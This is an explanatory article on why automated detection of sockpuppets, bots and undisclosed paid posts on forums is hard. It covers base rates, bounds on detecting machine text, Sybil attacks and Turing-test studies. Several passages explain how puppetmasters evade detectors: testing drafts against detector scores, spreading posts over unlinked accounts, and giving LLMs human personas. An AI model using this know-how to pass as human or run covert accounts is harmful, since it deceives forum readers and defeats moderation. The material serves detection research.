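# Detecting sockpuppet accounts and undisclosed paid content on online forums: why automated detection is so hard

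## What the terms mean and what a detector has to decide

On online forums, people answer one another in public threads under names they choose, without having to give their real ones. Examples include Reddit, the comment sections under news articles, and Wikipedia's talk pages. Opening an account usually takes an email address and a minute or two, and little stops the same person from opening another. This makes it easy for one person to pose as several, for a program to pose as a person, or for a company to pay somebody to pose as a happy customer. Researchers have been building software to find such accounts for more than a decade, but it often does very well on test data and much worse on live forums. Part of the difficulty is deciding what to detect, because the word "fake" covers several different things.

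### The terms

A *sockpuppet* is an account run by someone who also runs at least one other account and hides the link. The person or organisation in control is the *puppetmaster*. Researchers draw the line in slightly different places. Kumar, Leskovec and colleagues (2017), in *An Army of Me*, a study of nine comment communities, drop the condition about hiding and count every account whose owner has a second one. Some of the owners they found made little secret of it: their accounts had similar display names, tended to post in separate discussions, and drew fewer downvotes and deletions than accounts that posed as different people. Raszewski and De Kock (2025), in *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning*, add that the accounts must at some point have run at the same time. That separates sockpuppetry from ban evasion, where somebody opens a new account only after losing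 the old one. (Confusingly, researchers who audit recommendation algorithms also say "sockpuppet" for their own test accounts, as in *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026).)

A *bot* is an account that uses software to produce or schedule its posts. Moderators worry about covert bots, but many bots are openly automated. *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 600 million comments since 2015 from Reddit's AutoModerator, which applies rules that moderators write. Reddit has also put an "App" label on the profiles of permitted automated accounts since March 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026).

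*Astroturfing*, named after a brand of artificial grass, is organised posting made to look like independent opinion. The term describes the campaign, whether its posts come from sockpuppets, bots or many real people with one account each.

*Undisclosed paid content* is a post whose author received money or another reward for it and does not say so. Marketers have a new reason to want such posts because chatbots may repeat them as genuine opinion, The Star reported in *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026). Those chatbots run on *large language models* (LLMs), AI systems that generate text, which can also write the posts.

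### Four questions in one

"Is this account fake?" can mean asking whether a machine wrote the text, whether the account is automated, whether its owner has another account, or whether somebody paid the author. The answers are independent of one another, as four invented accounts illustrate.

Marta is an engineer who reads English well but writes it slowly. She drafts her posts about bicycle repair, has an LLM rewrite them, and pastes in the result. Dana has one account, types every word herself, and gets $20 from a mattress company each time she recommends its product. Greg loses arguments about football and uses a second account to agree with himself. A script runs the fourth account, "oldgold88", and reposts popular comments that real people wrote years ago.

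| Account | Machine-written text? | Automated? | Shared owner? | Paid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | Yes | No | No | No |
| Dana | No | No | No | Yes |
| Greg | No | No | Yes | No |
| oldgold88 | No | Yes | No | No |

A perfect detector of machine-written text would flag Marta, who has deceived nobody about her opinions or interests, but not the other three. The same mismatch affects remedies. Business Standard (2026), citing a post by Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, reported that Reddit may require certain users to verify that a human is behind an account. Marta, Dana and Greg would all pass that check, and Greg could pass it for two accounts unless Reddit also checked whether the same person had already verified another one.

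In real campaigns the answers often coincide. If an agency runs fifty automated accounts for a client and fills them with LLM text, the answer to all four questions is yes, and a detector that can answer only one of them may still catch the campaign. Raszewski and De Kock note that human-like generated text is making sockpuppet detection harder to distinguish from bot campaign detection. But the answers differ often enough that researchers classify accounts on each dimension separately. Sun and colleagues review research on Twitter bots in which one scheme sorts accounts by whether they disclose their automation, another by how much a human takes part (with "cyborgs" in the middle), another by whether they act alone or in a network, and another by purpose.

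### The signals, and who can see them

*Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT* (Ferrara, 2023) sorts the evidence that early bot detectors used into activity, account metadata, content and network. On a forum, these correspond to the timing of posts, profile details such as account age, the text of posts, and who replies to whom and who votes for what. The company that runs the forum also has technical data from visits, namely the IP address, which identifies an internet connection, and details of the device and browser.

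Different signals help answer different questions. Text is most informative about machine writing, timing can reveal a script, and a shared connection or device can link two accounts to one owner. None of these signals is direct evidence of payment, because the money changes hands elsewhere, and none is conclusive even where it applies. People in one household may share an IP address, for example, and an insomniac may post at all hours. Ferrara points out that hand-written rules flag some genuine users who behave like bots and miss some bots that behave like genuine users.

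Who gets to see these signals matters as much as what they are. The table describes Reddit in 2026.

| Signal | The platform | A volunteer moderator | An outside researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | All posts, including removed ones | Posts in the moderator's own community, including removed ones, and public posts elsewhere | Posts that are still public, or that somebody archived |
| Profile and history | Everything | The full history for 28 days after a user interacts with the community, then whatever the user leaves visible | Whatever the user leaves visible, plus archives |
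| Timing | Posts, votes and visits | Posts | Posts |
| Votes and network | Who voted for what, and who replied to whom | Vote totals and public replies | Vote totals and public replies |
| IP address and device | Yes, for a limited time | No | No, unless the platform shares it |

The 28-day window dates from June 2025, when Reddit began letting users hide their past posts from other people. Stuff (2025) quoted the company as saying that when a user posts or comments in a community, or writes to its moderators, the moderators can see the user's full history for the next 28 days. Votes were already private, as Chipp.in noted.

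According to Reddit's privacy policy, as reproduced by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas (2026), the company collects IP addresses, browser and operating-system details and device identifiers, and it deletes IP addresses after 100 days, except for the one used to sign up. This limit protects users' privacy, but it also means that IP records can link two accounts older than that only through their signup addresses and recent visits.

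Moderators normally see almost none of this. When Reddit's spam filter removes a post, they learn little more than that the post is gone. The blogger lyra (2026), in *A peek into Reddit's anti-spam internals*, describes an hour in 2021 when a display error exposed the filter's reasons to a moderator of a few small communities. The entries gave a spam score, the account's age, the number of reports against it, the network provider, the email domain, and browser and connection data. Reddit has surely changed its filter since then, but moderators probably still see much less than the filter uses. Other hosts also withhold data from moderators. Under Scored's *IP bans* policy, for example, moderators can ban an IP address from their community without being able to see it.

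Outside researchers, who write most of the published papers on detection, have the most limited data. They can download large archives of Reddit posts, such as the one Sun and colleagues used, but the data that platforms officially provide to researchers is incomplete. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* compares what test accounts saw on TikTok and Instagram with what the platforms later let researchers retrieve. The missing posts include ones that users deleted or moderators removed in the meantime. These gaps matter more for research on fake accounts than for most other research, because the posts a platform removed are disproportionately the ones under study.

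### How to score a detector

Suppose a forum has 1,000 accounts, of which 100 are fake, and a detector gives these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Genuine | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Suppose a forum has 100 fake accounts and 900 genuine ones, and a detector flags 80 of the fake accounts and 45 of the genuine ones. *Recall* is the share of fake accounts that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of genuine accounts that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. *Precision* is the share of flagged accounts that are fake, here 80 of 125, or 64%. A moderator who banned every flagged account would therefore be wrong about one time in three, even though the detector flags only 5% of genuine accounts. Precision also depends on the *base rate*, the share of all accounts that are fake.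 If recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, precision falls as fakes become rarer.

Most detectors give each account a score and flag those above a chosen cut-off. Lowering the cut-off raises both recall and the false-positive rate. To compare detectors without choosing a cut-off, researchers report the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen fake account gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC does not change with the base rate, which makes it convenient for papers but of limited use to a moderator, who needs to know how many of the flagged accounts are genuine.

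A detector's performance depends on what it has to decide. Kumar and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.90 when their software had to tell pairs of accounts with one owner from pairs of unrelated accounts, but only 0.68 when it had to judge a single account. Shared ownership is a relation between accounts, so a detector that looks at only one of them loses much of the evidence.

### Where the right answers come from

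All these measures need *ground truth*, independent knowledge of which accounts are fake, which hardly anyone has. Kumar and colleagues had unusually good data because Disqus, which hosted the nine communities, gave them complete activity records for 2.9 million users, with anonymised IP addresses. But no list of known sockpuppets existed, so they used a rule that grouped two accounts together if both posted from the same IP address, in the same discussion, within 15 minutes, on at least three occasions. They first discarded the most heavily shared addresses, because a whole company or country can share one.

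The rule identified 3,656 sockpuppets, about one user in 800. The researchers deliberately made it strict, and they say a looser rule might have found more sockpuppets but also produced more false positives. A puppetmaster's accounts counted as ordinary users if they did not fit the pattern. The rule probably also inflated the 0.90 figure, because the strongest predictors included how two accounts interact, and the researchers had selected the pairs for appearing in the same discussions at the same time.

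Wikipedia provides verdicts, which are better than a rule. Editors argue a case in public before an administrator, who may add evidence from technical logs. But investigations cover only people someone has accused. Raszewski and De Kock, who assembled 23,610 of these cases, took their "genuine" examples from editors without a confirmed sockpuppet label. They aimed for two genuine edits per sockpuppet edit, a ratio they call arbitrary because nobody knows the true one. Wikipedia also does not archive false accusations together, so they could not calculate how often accusations are correct.

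*FISSION* (2026), a paper on bot detection, uses a larger Wikipedia dataset, with 132,890 sockpuppets and 3,179,197 accounts counted as benign. It treats all 23,369 accounts with conflicting labels as sockpuppets. Its main experiments keep only accounts with ten or more edits, which raises the share of sockpuppets from 4% to 41%. Leaving out accounts with almost no history is reasonable, but precision measured on the smaller group would be a poor guide to precision on Wikipedia as a whole.

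Fakes that nobody has caught can make a detector's measured recall too high and its measured precision too low. In the earlier example of a forum with 1,000 accounts, suppose that 100 of the 900 "genuine" accounts are uncaught fakes, and that the detector flags only 10 of them because it learned from caught ones. Its true recall is then 90 of 200, or 45%, rather than the reported 80%. Its true precision is 90 of 125, or 72%, rather than the reported 64%, because 10 correct flags were counted as errors. Nobody can make this correction in practice because it requires knowing how many fakes remain uncaught.

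Some researchers check flagged accounts by hand. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026), a study of a platform whose members are AI agents, classed 115,232 of 174,458 accounts as puppets based on four behavioural signals. A manual check of 200 random flagged accounts confirmed 94% of them. This estimates precision but not recall, which would require a search for puppets among the 59,226 unflagged accounts. The meaning of the 94% also depends on what the inspectors were confirming. The signal that flagged the most accounts was a run of posts less than a second apart, which is good evidence of automation but weak evidence that two accounts have the same owner.

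The same difficulty makes it hard to count the bots on a forum. Sun and colleagues built the most complete public dataset of Reddit bots so far, with 3,389 accounts and their posting histories from 2005 to 2025. They took accounts with at least ten votes from two websites that record when Reddit users reply "good bot" or "bad bot" to a comment. They then sorted the accounts into 18 types, including gaming, politics and moderation bots. The number of active bots peaked during the COVID-19 pandemic and began to fall in early 2022, more than a year before Reddit started charging for the data access that many bots relied on.

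Sun and colleagues warn that the decline does not show that automation on Reddit has decreased, since LLMs may have made bots harder for users to spot. They say they are probably undercounting malicious bots, because a covert bot gets onto the list only if users recognise it, and it may delete its account before ten people have voted. They also suggest that covert bots are arguably a smaller problem on Reddit than elsewhere because of heavy moderation and voting. That may be right, but it can't be confirmed from a list of bots that users noticed.

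## What mathematics says about the limits of detection

Some limits on detection would remain even if a forum had perfect ground truth and unlimited computing power. The simplest follows arithmetically from the rarity of fake accounts.

### Rare fakes and false alarms

On a forum with 1,000,000 accounts, 1% of them fake, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 9,000 of the 10,000 fake accounts and 9,900 of the 990,000 genuine ones. Its precision would be about 48%, because 9,000 of its 18,900 flags would be correct.

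The general formula is:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Odds make it easier to see what drives the result. To get the odds that a flagged account is fake, take the odds that any account is fake (here 1 to 99) and multiply them by recall divided by the false-positive rate (here 90). That gives 90 to 99, slightly worse than even. The same detector does very differently at other base rates:

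| Share of accounts that are fake | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 1% | 48% |
| 1 in 800 | 10% |

The first row resembles a common laboratory test, with equal numbers of fake and genuine cases. The last row uses the share of sockpuppets that Kumar and colleagues found with their strict rule. Even if a detector's recall and false-positive rate stay the same when it moves from the laboratory to a forum, its flags can go from almost always right to usually wrong.

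Computer-security researchers met this problem earlier, in software that monitors networks for break-ins. *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) argued that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such software. The same is true in the forum example. Raising recall from 90% to 100% lifts precision only from 48% to 50%, while cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% lifts it to 90%. To reach 95% precision, the detector could wrongly flag only about one genuine account in 2,000. Even confirming a rate that low is hard, because a test on 1,000 genuine accounts would produce an average of only 0.5 errors.

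A precision of 48% matters much less if a flag leads to a second check instead of a ban. Suppose a second detector has the same error rates as the first, but their mistakes are unrelated. Running it on the 18,900 flagged accounts would leave 8,100 fakes and 99 genuine accounts, a precision of about 99%. But detectors' mistakes are often related. A genuine user who posts at odd hours through a shared connection may well look suspicious to both.

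### How far apart human and machine text are

Whether any detector can reach 90% recall with 1% false positives depends on how much the fakes differ from the genuine cases. For machine-written text, *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) expresses this dependence as a formula using the *total variation distance* (TV), a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. One distribution gives the probability of every possible post when a human is writing, and the other gives it when a machine is. For any set of possible posts, the probability that a machine's post falls in the set can differ from the probability that a human's does. TV is the largest such difference over all sets. It is 0 if humans and machines write the same things equally often, and 1 if they never write the same thing.

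The best possible detector then obeys:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The proof uses the fact that any detector with a cut-off divides all possible posts into those it flags and those it does not. Its recall is the probability that it flags a machine's post, and its false-positive rate is the probability that it flags a human's post. TV is the largest possible gap between these two probabilities for any set of flagged posts, so recall can exceed the false-positive rate by at most TV. The AUROC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate for every cut-off. This curve cannot rise above a line that starts at height TV and climbs at 45 degrees until it reaches 1. The space above that line is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV. Subtracting its area, (1 − TV)²/2, from 1 gives the bound.

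If the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and machine posts is 0.1, no detector can have an AUROC above about 0.6. An AUROC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55. The detector in the base-rate example, with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, requires a TV of at least 0.89, so it is possible only where human and machine posts hardly overlap.

The bound holds for any two distributions, but the prediction that detection will get harder also depends on better models having a smaller TV from human text. Sadasivan and colleagues call this intuitive but very difficult to analyse precisely, because nobody can estimate the true TV from a limited sample of texts. They tested it in two simplified settings. One was an invented language with three-token sequences, where they could calculate TV exactly. The other used four sizes of the 2019 language model GPT-2, with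 its vocabulary merged into five groups. In both, larger models were closer to the original text. This is fairly weak evidence about current chatbots. Merging words into groups hides most of the ways two texts can differ, and developers now tune chatbots towards a particular helpful manner, which may make their writing more distinctive. But a chatbot's default style is not what matters most, since a puppetmaster can use a model tuned to imitate a particular community. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) reaches the same pessimistic conclusion using information theory, and it also depends on machine text converging on human text.

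Developers could make detection easier with a *watermark*, a statistical pattern in an LLM's word choices that readers do not notice but software can find. A watermark can bring the total variation distance (TV) between human and LLM text close to 1, even when the LLM text seems human. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that this works only if every major model has a watermark, because otherwise a puppetmaster can choose a model without one.

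### What more posts add

The calculation so far is for a single text, but accounts usually have more than one post. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) accept the bound but apply it to a collection of texts, with a Twitter account as their motivating example. Small differences add up, so the TV between a hundred human posts and a hundred machine posts can be close to 1 even when the TV between single posts is small.

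Suppose a feature, such as a tidy closing sentence, appears in 30% of human posts and 40% of machine posts. A detector that looks for it in one post has an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than guessing. In 100 independent posts, a human will have about 30 with the feature and a machine about 40, each give or take five. The two ranges overlap, but a detector that counts the posts with the feature has an AUROC of about 0.93.

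| Independent posts per account | AUROC | Recall with 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | About 1% |
| 10 | 0.68 | About 5% |
| 100 | 0.93 | About 42% |
| 400 | Above 0.99 | About 97% |

The right-hand column shows why an AUROC of 0.93 is less useful than it sounds. On a forum where 1% of the accounts are automated, fewer than a third of the accounts flagged at that cut-off would be automated.

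Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the number of samples a detector needs grows as 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between human and machine text. Detection is therefore possible in principle whenever TV is above zero, but if a better model halves TV, a detector needs about four times as many posts. The 2023 survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* compares the two results and calls the single-text conclusion pessimistic because it ignores how much text is available.

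The experiments in Chakraborty and colleagues' paper support the idea that detection improves with more text. On news articles and Wikipedia passages, the AUROC of off-the-shelf detectors rose from around 0.5 to 0.9 as the texts got longer. A simple classifier improved from 0.73 to 0.97 when it judged two passages from the same source together rather than one. But if the scores follow a bell curve, a second independent passage should raise 0.73 only to about 0.81, so the pairs probably helped in some other way as well.

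A puppetmaster can undo the gain by spreading posts across accounts. If 100 machine-written posts come from 100 accounts that nobody has linked, a detector has only one post per account, and its AUROC falls back to 0.55. The forum still contains the same evidence, but combining it requires knowing which posts come from the same puppetmaster, which is what the detector was supposed to identify.

Short posts are also hard to attribute. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) analyses how to tell which of two known models wrote a text. The error rates of its tests shrink exponentially as the text gets longer, and the paper proves that in general no test can do better than that. This helps with essays, but much less with forum comments, many of which are a sentence long.

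The table also assumes that posts are independent, which they rarely are. An account that comments on bicycle repair every day will repeat its subjects and phrases. If its 100 posts came in ten batches of near-copies, they would carry about as much information as ten independent posts, and the AUROC would drop from 0.93 to 0.68. Chakraborty and colleagues also analyze dependent texts, and find that detection requires more texts as the dependence gets stronger.

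Mixed authorship weakens the evidence further. *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026) proves that the larger the share of passages in a machine-written text that are statistically just like human writing, the more sentences a detector needs. In the running example, if a human wrote half of an account's posts, the feature would appear in 35% of the account's posts instead of 40%, and the AUROC on 100 posts would fall to about 0.78.

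All these results assume that TV stays fixed as the number of posts grows. In *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text*, Ponde, Das and colleagues (2026) consider an adversary who has samples of a person's writing and keeps rewriting machine text to resemble it. They prove that, under certain conditions, the distribution of the rewritten text approaches the human one. If so, the number of posts a detector needs can grow faster than the account produces them. But the result is purely theoretical, and its conditions are demanding. The model assumes that the human and the machine choose among the same possible phrasings of the same content, with the sentences in the same order. Real people also differ from machines in what they choose to say, and this kind of rewriting would not change that. Ponde and colleagues add that their guarantees can weaken as texts get longer.

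### Genuine writers who resemble machines

Both the bound and the reply treat human writing as one known distribution. Garland (2026) objects in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* that no such distribution exists, because each person writes differently and the detector usually has no information about how a given person writes. Some people normally write in a style close to a machine's, so a detector that catches machine-written text must also flag many of those people.

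Suppose that for 10% of writers, the total variation distance between their text and machine text is at most 0.05, and that a detector has 80% recall. The false-positive rate for these writers must be at least 80% − 5% = 75%. Even if the detector never flags anyone else by mistake, its overall false-positive rate is at least 7.5%. If the false-positive rate must be at most 1% for every writer, and the writer whose text is closest to machine text is at a distance of 0.05, recall cannot exceed 6%.

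Garland wrote about student essays and chose these numbers as an illustration, since nobody has measured the real ones. But the argument also applies to forums, where the low base rate makes the problem worse. If 1% of accounts were machine-run, a detector with 80% recall and a 7.5% false positive rate would have a precision below 10%. The problem would remain even if LLMs stopped improving, because it comes from the variety among people.

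Collecting more posts does not necessarily help these writers. Somebody who habitually uses the tidy closing sentence in 40% of posts looks just like the machine in the running example, and after 400 posts the detector will be almost certain, wrongly, that a machine wrote them. Comparing the posts with the person's own earlier writing might help, and Garland recommends that universities build profiles for this purpose. Forums already hold years of posts from long-standing members, but they have no such history for new accounts, and an account that has used an LLM from its first post will show no change.

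### Why accounts are not people

Pooling evidence works best when each person has one account, which is difficult to enforce. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) studied networks of computers that share work or storage and whose only information about each other comes from messages. In a *Sybil attack*, someone creates many false identities to gain influence in such a system. Douceur proved that these attacks are always possible without a central authority to certify identities, except under unrealistic assumptions about resources and coordination.

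The proof covers the ways to check a newcomer when no authority exists. One is to require something that uses resources, such as solving a computing puzzle. The puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with 500 times that participant's resources can pass as 500 participants. Everyone must also take the test at the same moment. Otherwise an attacker can reuse the same computer to pass it repeatedly under new names. Forums don't meet this condition because they admit new members one at a time throughout the year.

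A forum can instead rely on existing members to vouch for new ones. If 100 vouchers are enough, an attacker who controls 100 accepted identities can vouch for any number of others. Votes and reputation scores on forums work partly in this way, and sockpuppets can upvote one another. Even an attacker with minimal resources can gain 100 accepted identities if members test newcomers at different times. With 10,000 honest members, the attacker can present a different name to each group of 100.

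Most forums do have a central authority, the company or person that runs them, so the proof does not show that they must fail. But the owner certifies accounts, not people. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each participant gets only one identity, and that in practice somebody has to do this by hand or in person, which may be expensive. Proof of personhood, a check that a distinct human is behind an account, is an attempt to do it more cheaply. Forums that use IP addresses instead rely on the organisations that allocate them. Douceur warned in 2002 that this protection is fragile, because a seemingly unrelated technical change, such as a proposed privacy feature for internet addresses, could remove it.

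The result is about keeping false identities out. A forum can still look for them afterwards by comparing what accounts do, which is called *coordination detection*. But the base rate is much lower for pairs of accounts than for single accounts. A forum with 1,000,000 accounts has about 500 billion possible pairs. If 10,000 of the accounts are sockpuppets, and each puppetmaster has two, only 5,000 of those pairs are real links. A detector that wrongly linked one unrelated pair in a million would produce about 500,000 false links. Software therefore has to narrow down the candidates first, for instance to accounts that have shared an IP address, and it will miss any puppetmaster who avoids what the filter looks for.

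### Training against a detector

The limits described so far apply even to fakes that never adapt. Detection is harder still when a puppetmaster can consult the detector, because they can compare the suspicion scores of two drafts and post the one that looks more human. Anyone training a text generator can also use these scores as a reward, and the generator will gradually produce more of what the detector accepts.

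*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) uses this idea to produce realistic images. One neural network, the generator, makes fakes, and another, the discriminator, estimates the probability that a sample is real. The two train against each other, like counterfeiters and police in the paper's analogy. For any given generator, the best discriminator scores each sample by dividing its frequency in the real data by the sum of its frequencies in the real and generated data. A sample that is three times as common in the real data as in the generated data scores 0.75. The generator improves by producing more samples with high scores and fewer with low scores. It cannot improve further when every sample is equally common in both, and the best discriminator then scores everything 1/2. TV is then zero, so no detector can do better than guessing.

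Goodfellow and colleagues prove that training reaches this equilibrium if both networks have enough capacity and the discriminator becomes optimal at every step. They acknowledge that this guarantee does not extend to real networks, and forums are even further from these ideal conditions.

The generator in the idealised game gets precise feedback on every attempt, but a puppetmaster often learns only that a post or an account has disappeared, and may lose the account in finding out. A *shadowban* hides an account's posts from others without telling its owner, so the puppetmaster doesn't get even that feedback. Forums therefore have good reason to keep their detection scores secret, though puppetmasters lose less with each attempt when new accounts are easy to get.

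Puppetmasters want their accounts to promote something as well as look human. If a hundred accounts posted exactly as ordinary users do, they would recommend the client's mattress no more often than ordinary users do, and the campaign would be pointless. A campaign therefore has to differ from genuine discussion somewhere, though the difference may show up only across many accounts. A single post may show no difference, particularly when its author is a paid human like Dana, because the payment may leave no trace in the text.

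Beating one detector is also easier than becoming undetectable. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, proved that a generator can leave a discriminator of limited size doing no better than chance, even when the fakes are very different from the real data. It can do this by memorising a large enough sample of real examples. The "oldgold88" script from earlier does much the same when it reposts old comments. A detector that judges each post by its style will find nothing wrong, because humans wrote every word, but a search for duplicates would catch the account immediately. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also notes that a discriminator may find no difference only because it is too weak.

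A detector's success is stronger evidence about how much human and machine texts differ than its failure is. Garland explains that an accuracy of 95% on equal numbers of human and machine texts implies a TV of at least 0.9 between the two groups, whereas an accuracy of 50% may only mean that the detector is poor. High laboratory scores therefore show that the texts in the test were far apart, but not that the texts a puppetmaster writes after seeing the detector will be.

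Defenders can retrain too. *DACTYL* (2025), which introduces a collection of machine-written texts for testing detectors, answers the objection that each new detector will only prompt new evasion. It argues that bot detection has been an arms race since 2010 without researchers giving up, and that a detector only has to work for a considerable time. That is a reasonable standard for a forum, since a campaign that has to keep rebuilding its tools may stop being worth the money. But retraining needs examples of the fakes that currently get through. In the idealised game, the training program has these examples because it generates the fakes itself and can label them correctly. On a forum, the people training the detector know only about the fake accounts that somebody has caught.

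## How well people tell machine writing from human writing

Fake accounts on forums are often caught by readers who report posts or moderators who remove them. If people are bad at recognising machine writing, software trained on their judgements will repeat their mistakes. *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues, 2024) calls this the "ground-truth label problem", a term from earlier work on bots. Most experiments on how well people recognise machine writing are based on a game that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950.

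### Turing's imitation game

In Turing's game, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman and tries to identify the woman, while the man pretends to be her. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place. In the usual modern version, the interrogator talks to one human and one machine, and the machine passes if interrogators can't reliably pick out the human. Researchers often quote a pass mark of fooling 30% of interrogators after five minutes, but *Who are you?* (2026) notes that this figure comes from a separate prediction Turing made about machines around the year 2000.

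In most ways, a forum reader has a harder task than the interrogator in Turing's test. The interrogator can ask questions, while the reader usually sees finished posts, many only a sentence or two long. The interrogator also knows that exactly one of the two witnesses is a machine, but nobody tells the reader there is anything to detect. The machine in the test has to answer on the spot, whereas someone running sockpuppets can generate twenty replies and post the best one. The reader does have some advantages, such as access to an account's history and to other readers' opinions.

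In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran Turing tests with 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. Each person played eight rounds, half as the interrogator and half as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with a human witness and an AI witness on a split screen for up to five minutes, typically exchanging eight messages per conversation. The researchers told some LLMs to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They told others little more than to convince the interrogator that they were human. They also included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could detect a weak opponent. Jones and Bergen later added 15-minute games in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026).

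The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

| Machine | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Online participants, 5 minutes | Online participants, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
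| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |

Across both groups, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real human 73% of the time. Reversing their choices would have given the right answer in 73% of those games, so the two witnesses did differ, but interrogators misread the difference. Jones and Bergen explain that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human, and that a machine can fit that idea better than many people do. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well if they too had played a slangy 19-year-old.

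Without the persona, GPT-4.5's overall win rate fell sharply, to 36%. Bergen commented in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. This offers forums little protection, because a puppetmaster can supply the persona.

Interrogators did no better than chance even with more time. Among online participants, LLaMa's win rate was 65% in five-minute games and 56% in 15-minute games, so the extra time may have helped a little, but the difference could also be luck. What people asked may matter more than how long they had. In the five-minute games, most interrogators made small talk. The most accurate ones said something bizarre or tried to override the machine's instructions, though Jones and Bergen can't tell whether these tactics worked or whether skilled interrogators happened to use them. A forum reader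 could try these tactics in a reply, but only after becoming suspicious.

### Insiders as judges

The undergraduates did better than the online participants, perhaps because they could ask about things that students on the same campus would know. Members of many forums share similar common ground, so they might be harder to fool than strangers.

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran a test in Finland, expecting a model to struggle with colloquial Finnish, which differs markedly from the written language and is probably scarce in training data. Each judge put written questions to a person and to ChatGPT 5.2, which had written its own role instructions and answered at about the same length as the person. In 36 games with no time limit, 17 final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong, and three judges were undecided. The judges did not show the predicted advantage,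 though the sample is small enough that their real accuracy could be as high as about two in three.

The judges' reasons help explain why. When they relied on language, most often on whether an answer sounded colloquial, they were wrong more often than right, because the model wrote colloquially too. They did better when they looked for signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes, or tested for known weaknesses of LLMs. Segersven and Henttonen also describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which an LLM used the right slang and facts but could not discuss fear or the discipline of training convincingly. Members of a climbing forum might therefore spot a machine that members of a general forum would miss, at least if the conversation turned to what climbing feels like.

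### Reading posts and threads

Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025), in *The Collective Turing Test*, used a test that more closely resembled a forum. They took real Reddit conversations and had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B write artificial ones under the same posts, with the same structure and about the same number of words. They told the models to behave like Reddit users but gave them no personas. The 203 participants saw real and artificial threads side by side and had to pick which was human.

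People picked the human thread out of a pair 61% of the time, with 66% for GPT-4o and 56% for Llama. This task is almost exactly what the AUROC measures, so the overall result corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.61. Bouleimen and colleagues suggest that Llama was harder to spot because Meta probably trained it on social media conversations, and because GPT-4o is tuned to be a polished assistant.

Longer threads did not reliably help participants, who did better with eight comments than with one but were close to guessing with sixteen. The mathematical result that evidence accumulates with more text describes a detector that counts every clue and forgets none, but a person reading sixteen comments for a survey may lose concentration.

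On LinkedIn, a networking site where people post about their work under their real names, people commonly write a draft and have an LLM rewrite it. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) took six real posts from before 2020 and had two models rewrite them under four instructions. Each of 214 participants rated one original and three rewritten posts, without knowing how many of each there were, and then judged whether a human had written each post without AI.

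Participants recognised 67.3% of the human posts but only 43.0% of the AI-rewritten ones. Overall, they were right 49.1% of the time, wrong 37.7% of the time, and answered "don't know" the rest of the time. The overall score doesn't show that they were guessing, because it partly reflects the mix of posts; someone who called every post AI would have scored 75%. Participants said "AI" for 43% of the rewritten posts and 22% of the originals, so they had some ability to tell them apart.

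Telling the models not to sound like AI did not make their posts harder to detect. Participants caught 44.6% of the posts rewritten under that instruction, compared with 38.7% of those the model had simply been told to refine. Joos and colleagues regard their detection rate as a likely upper bound, because participants were asked to look for AI and readers of a real feed are not. Researchers who planted accounts on live forums found that the accounts mostly went unnoticed.

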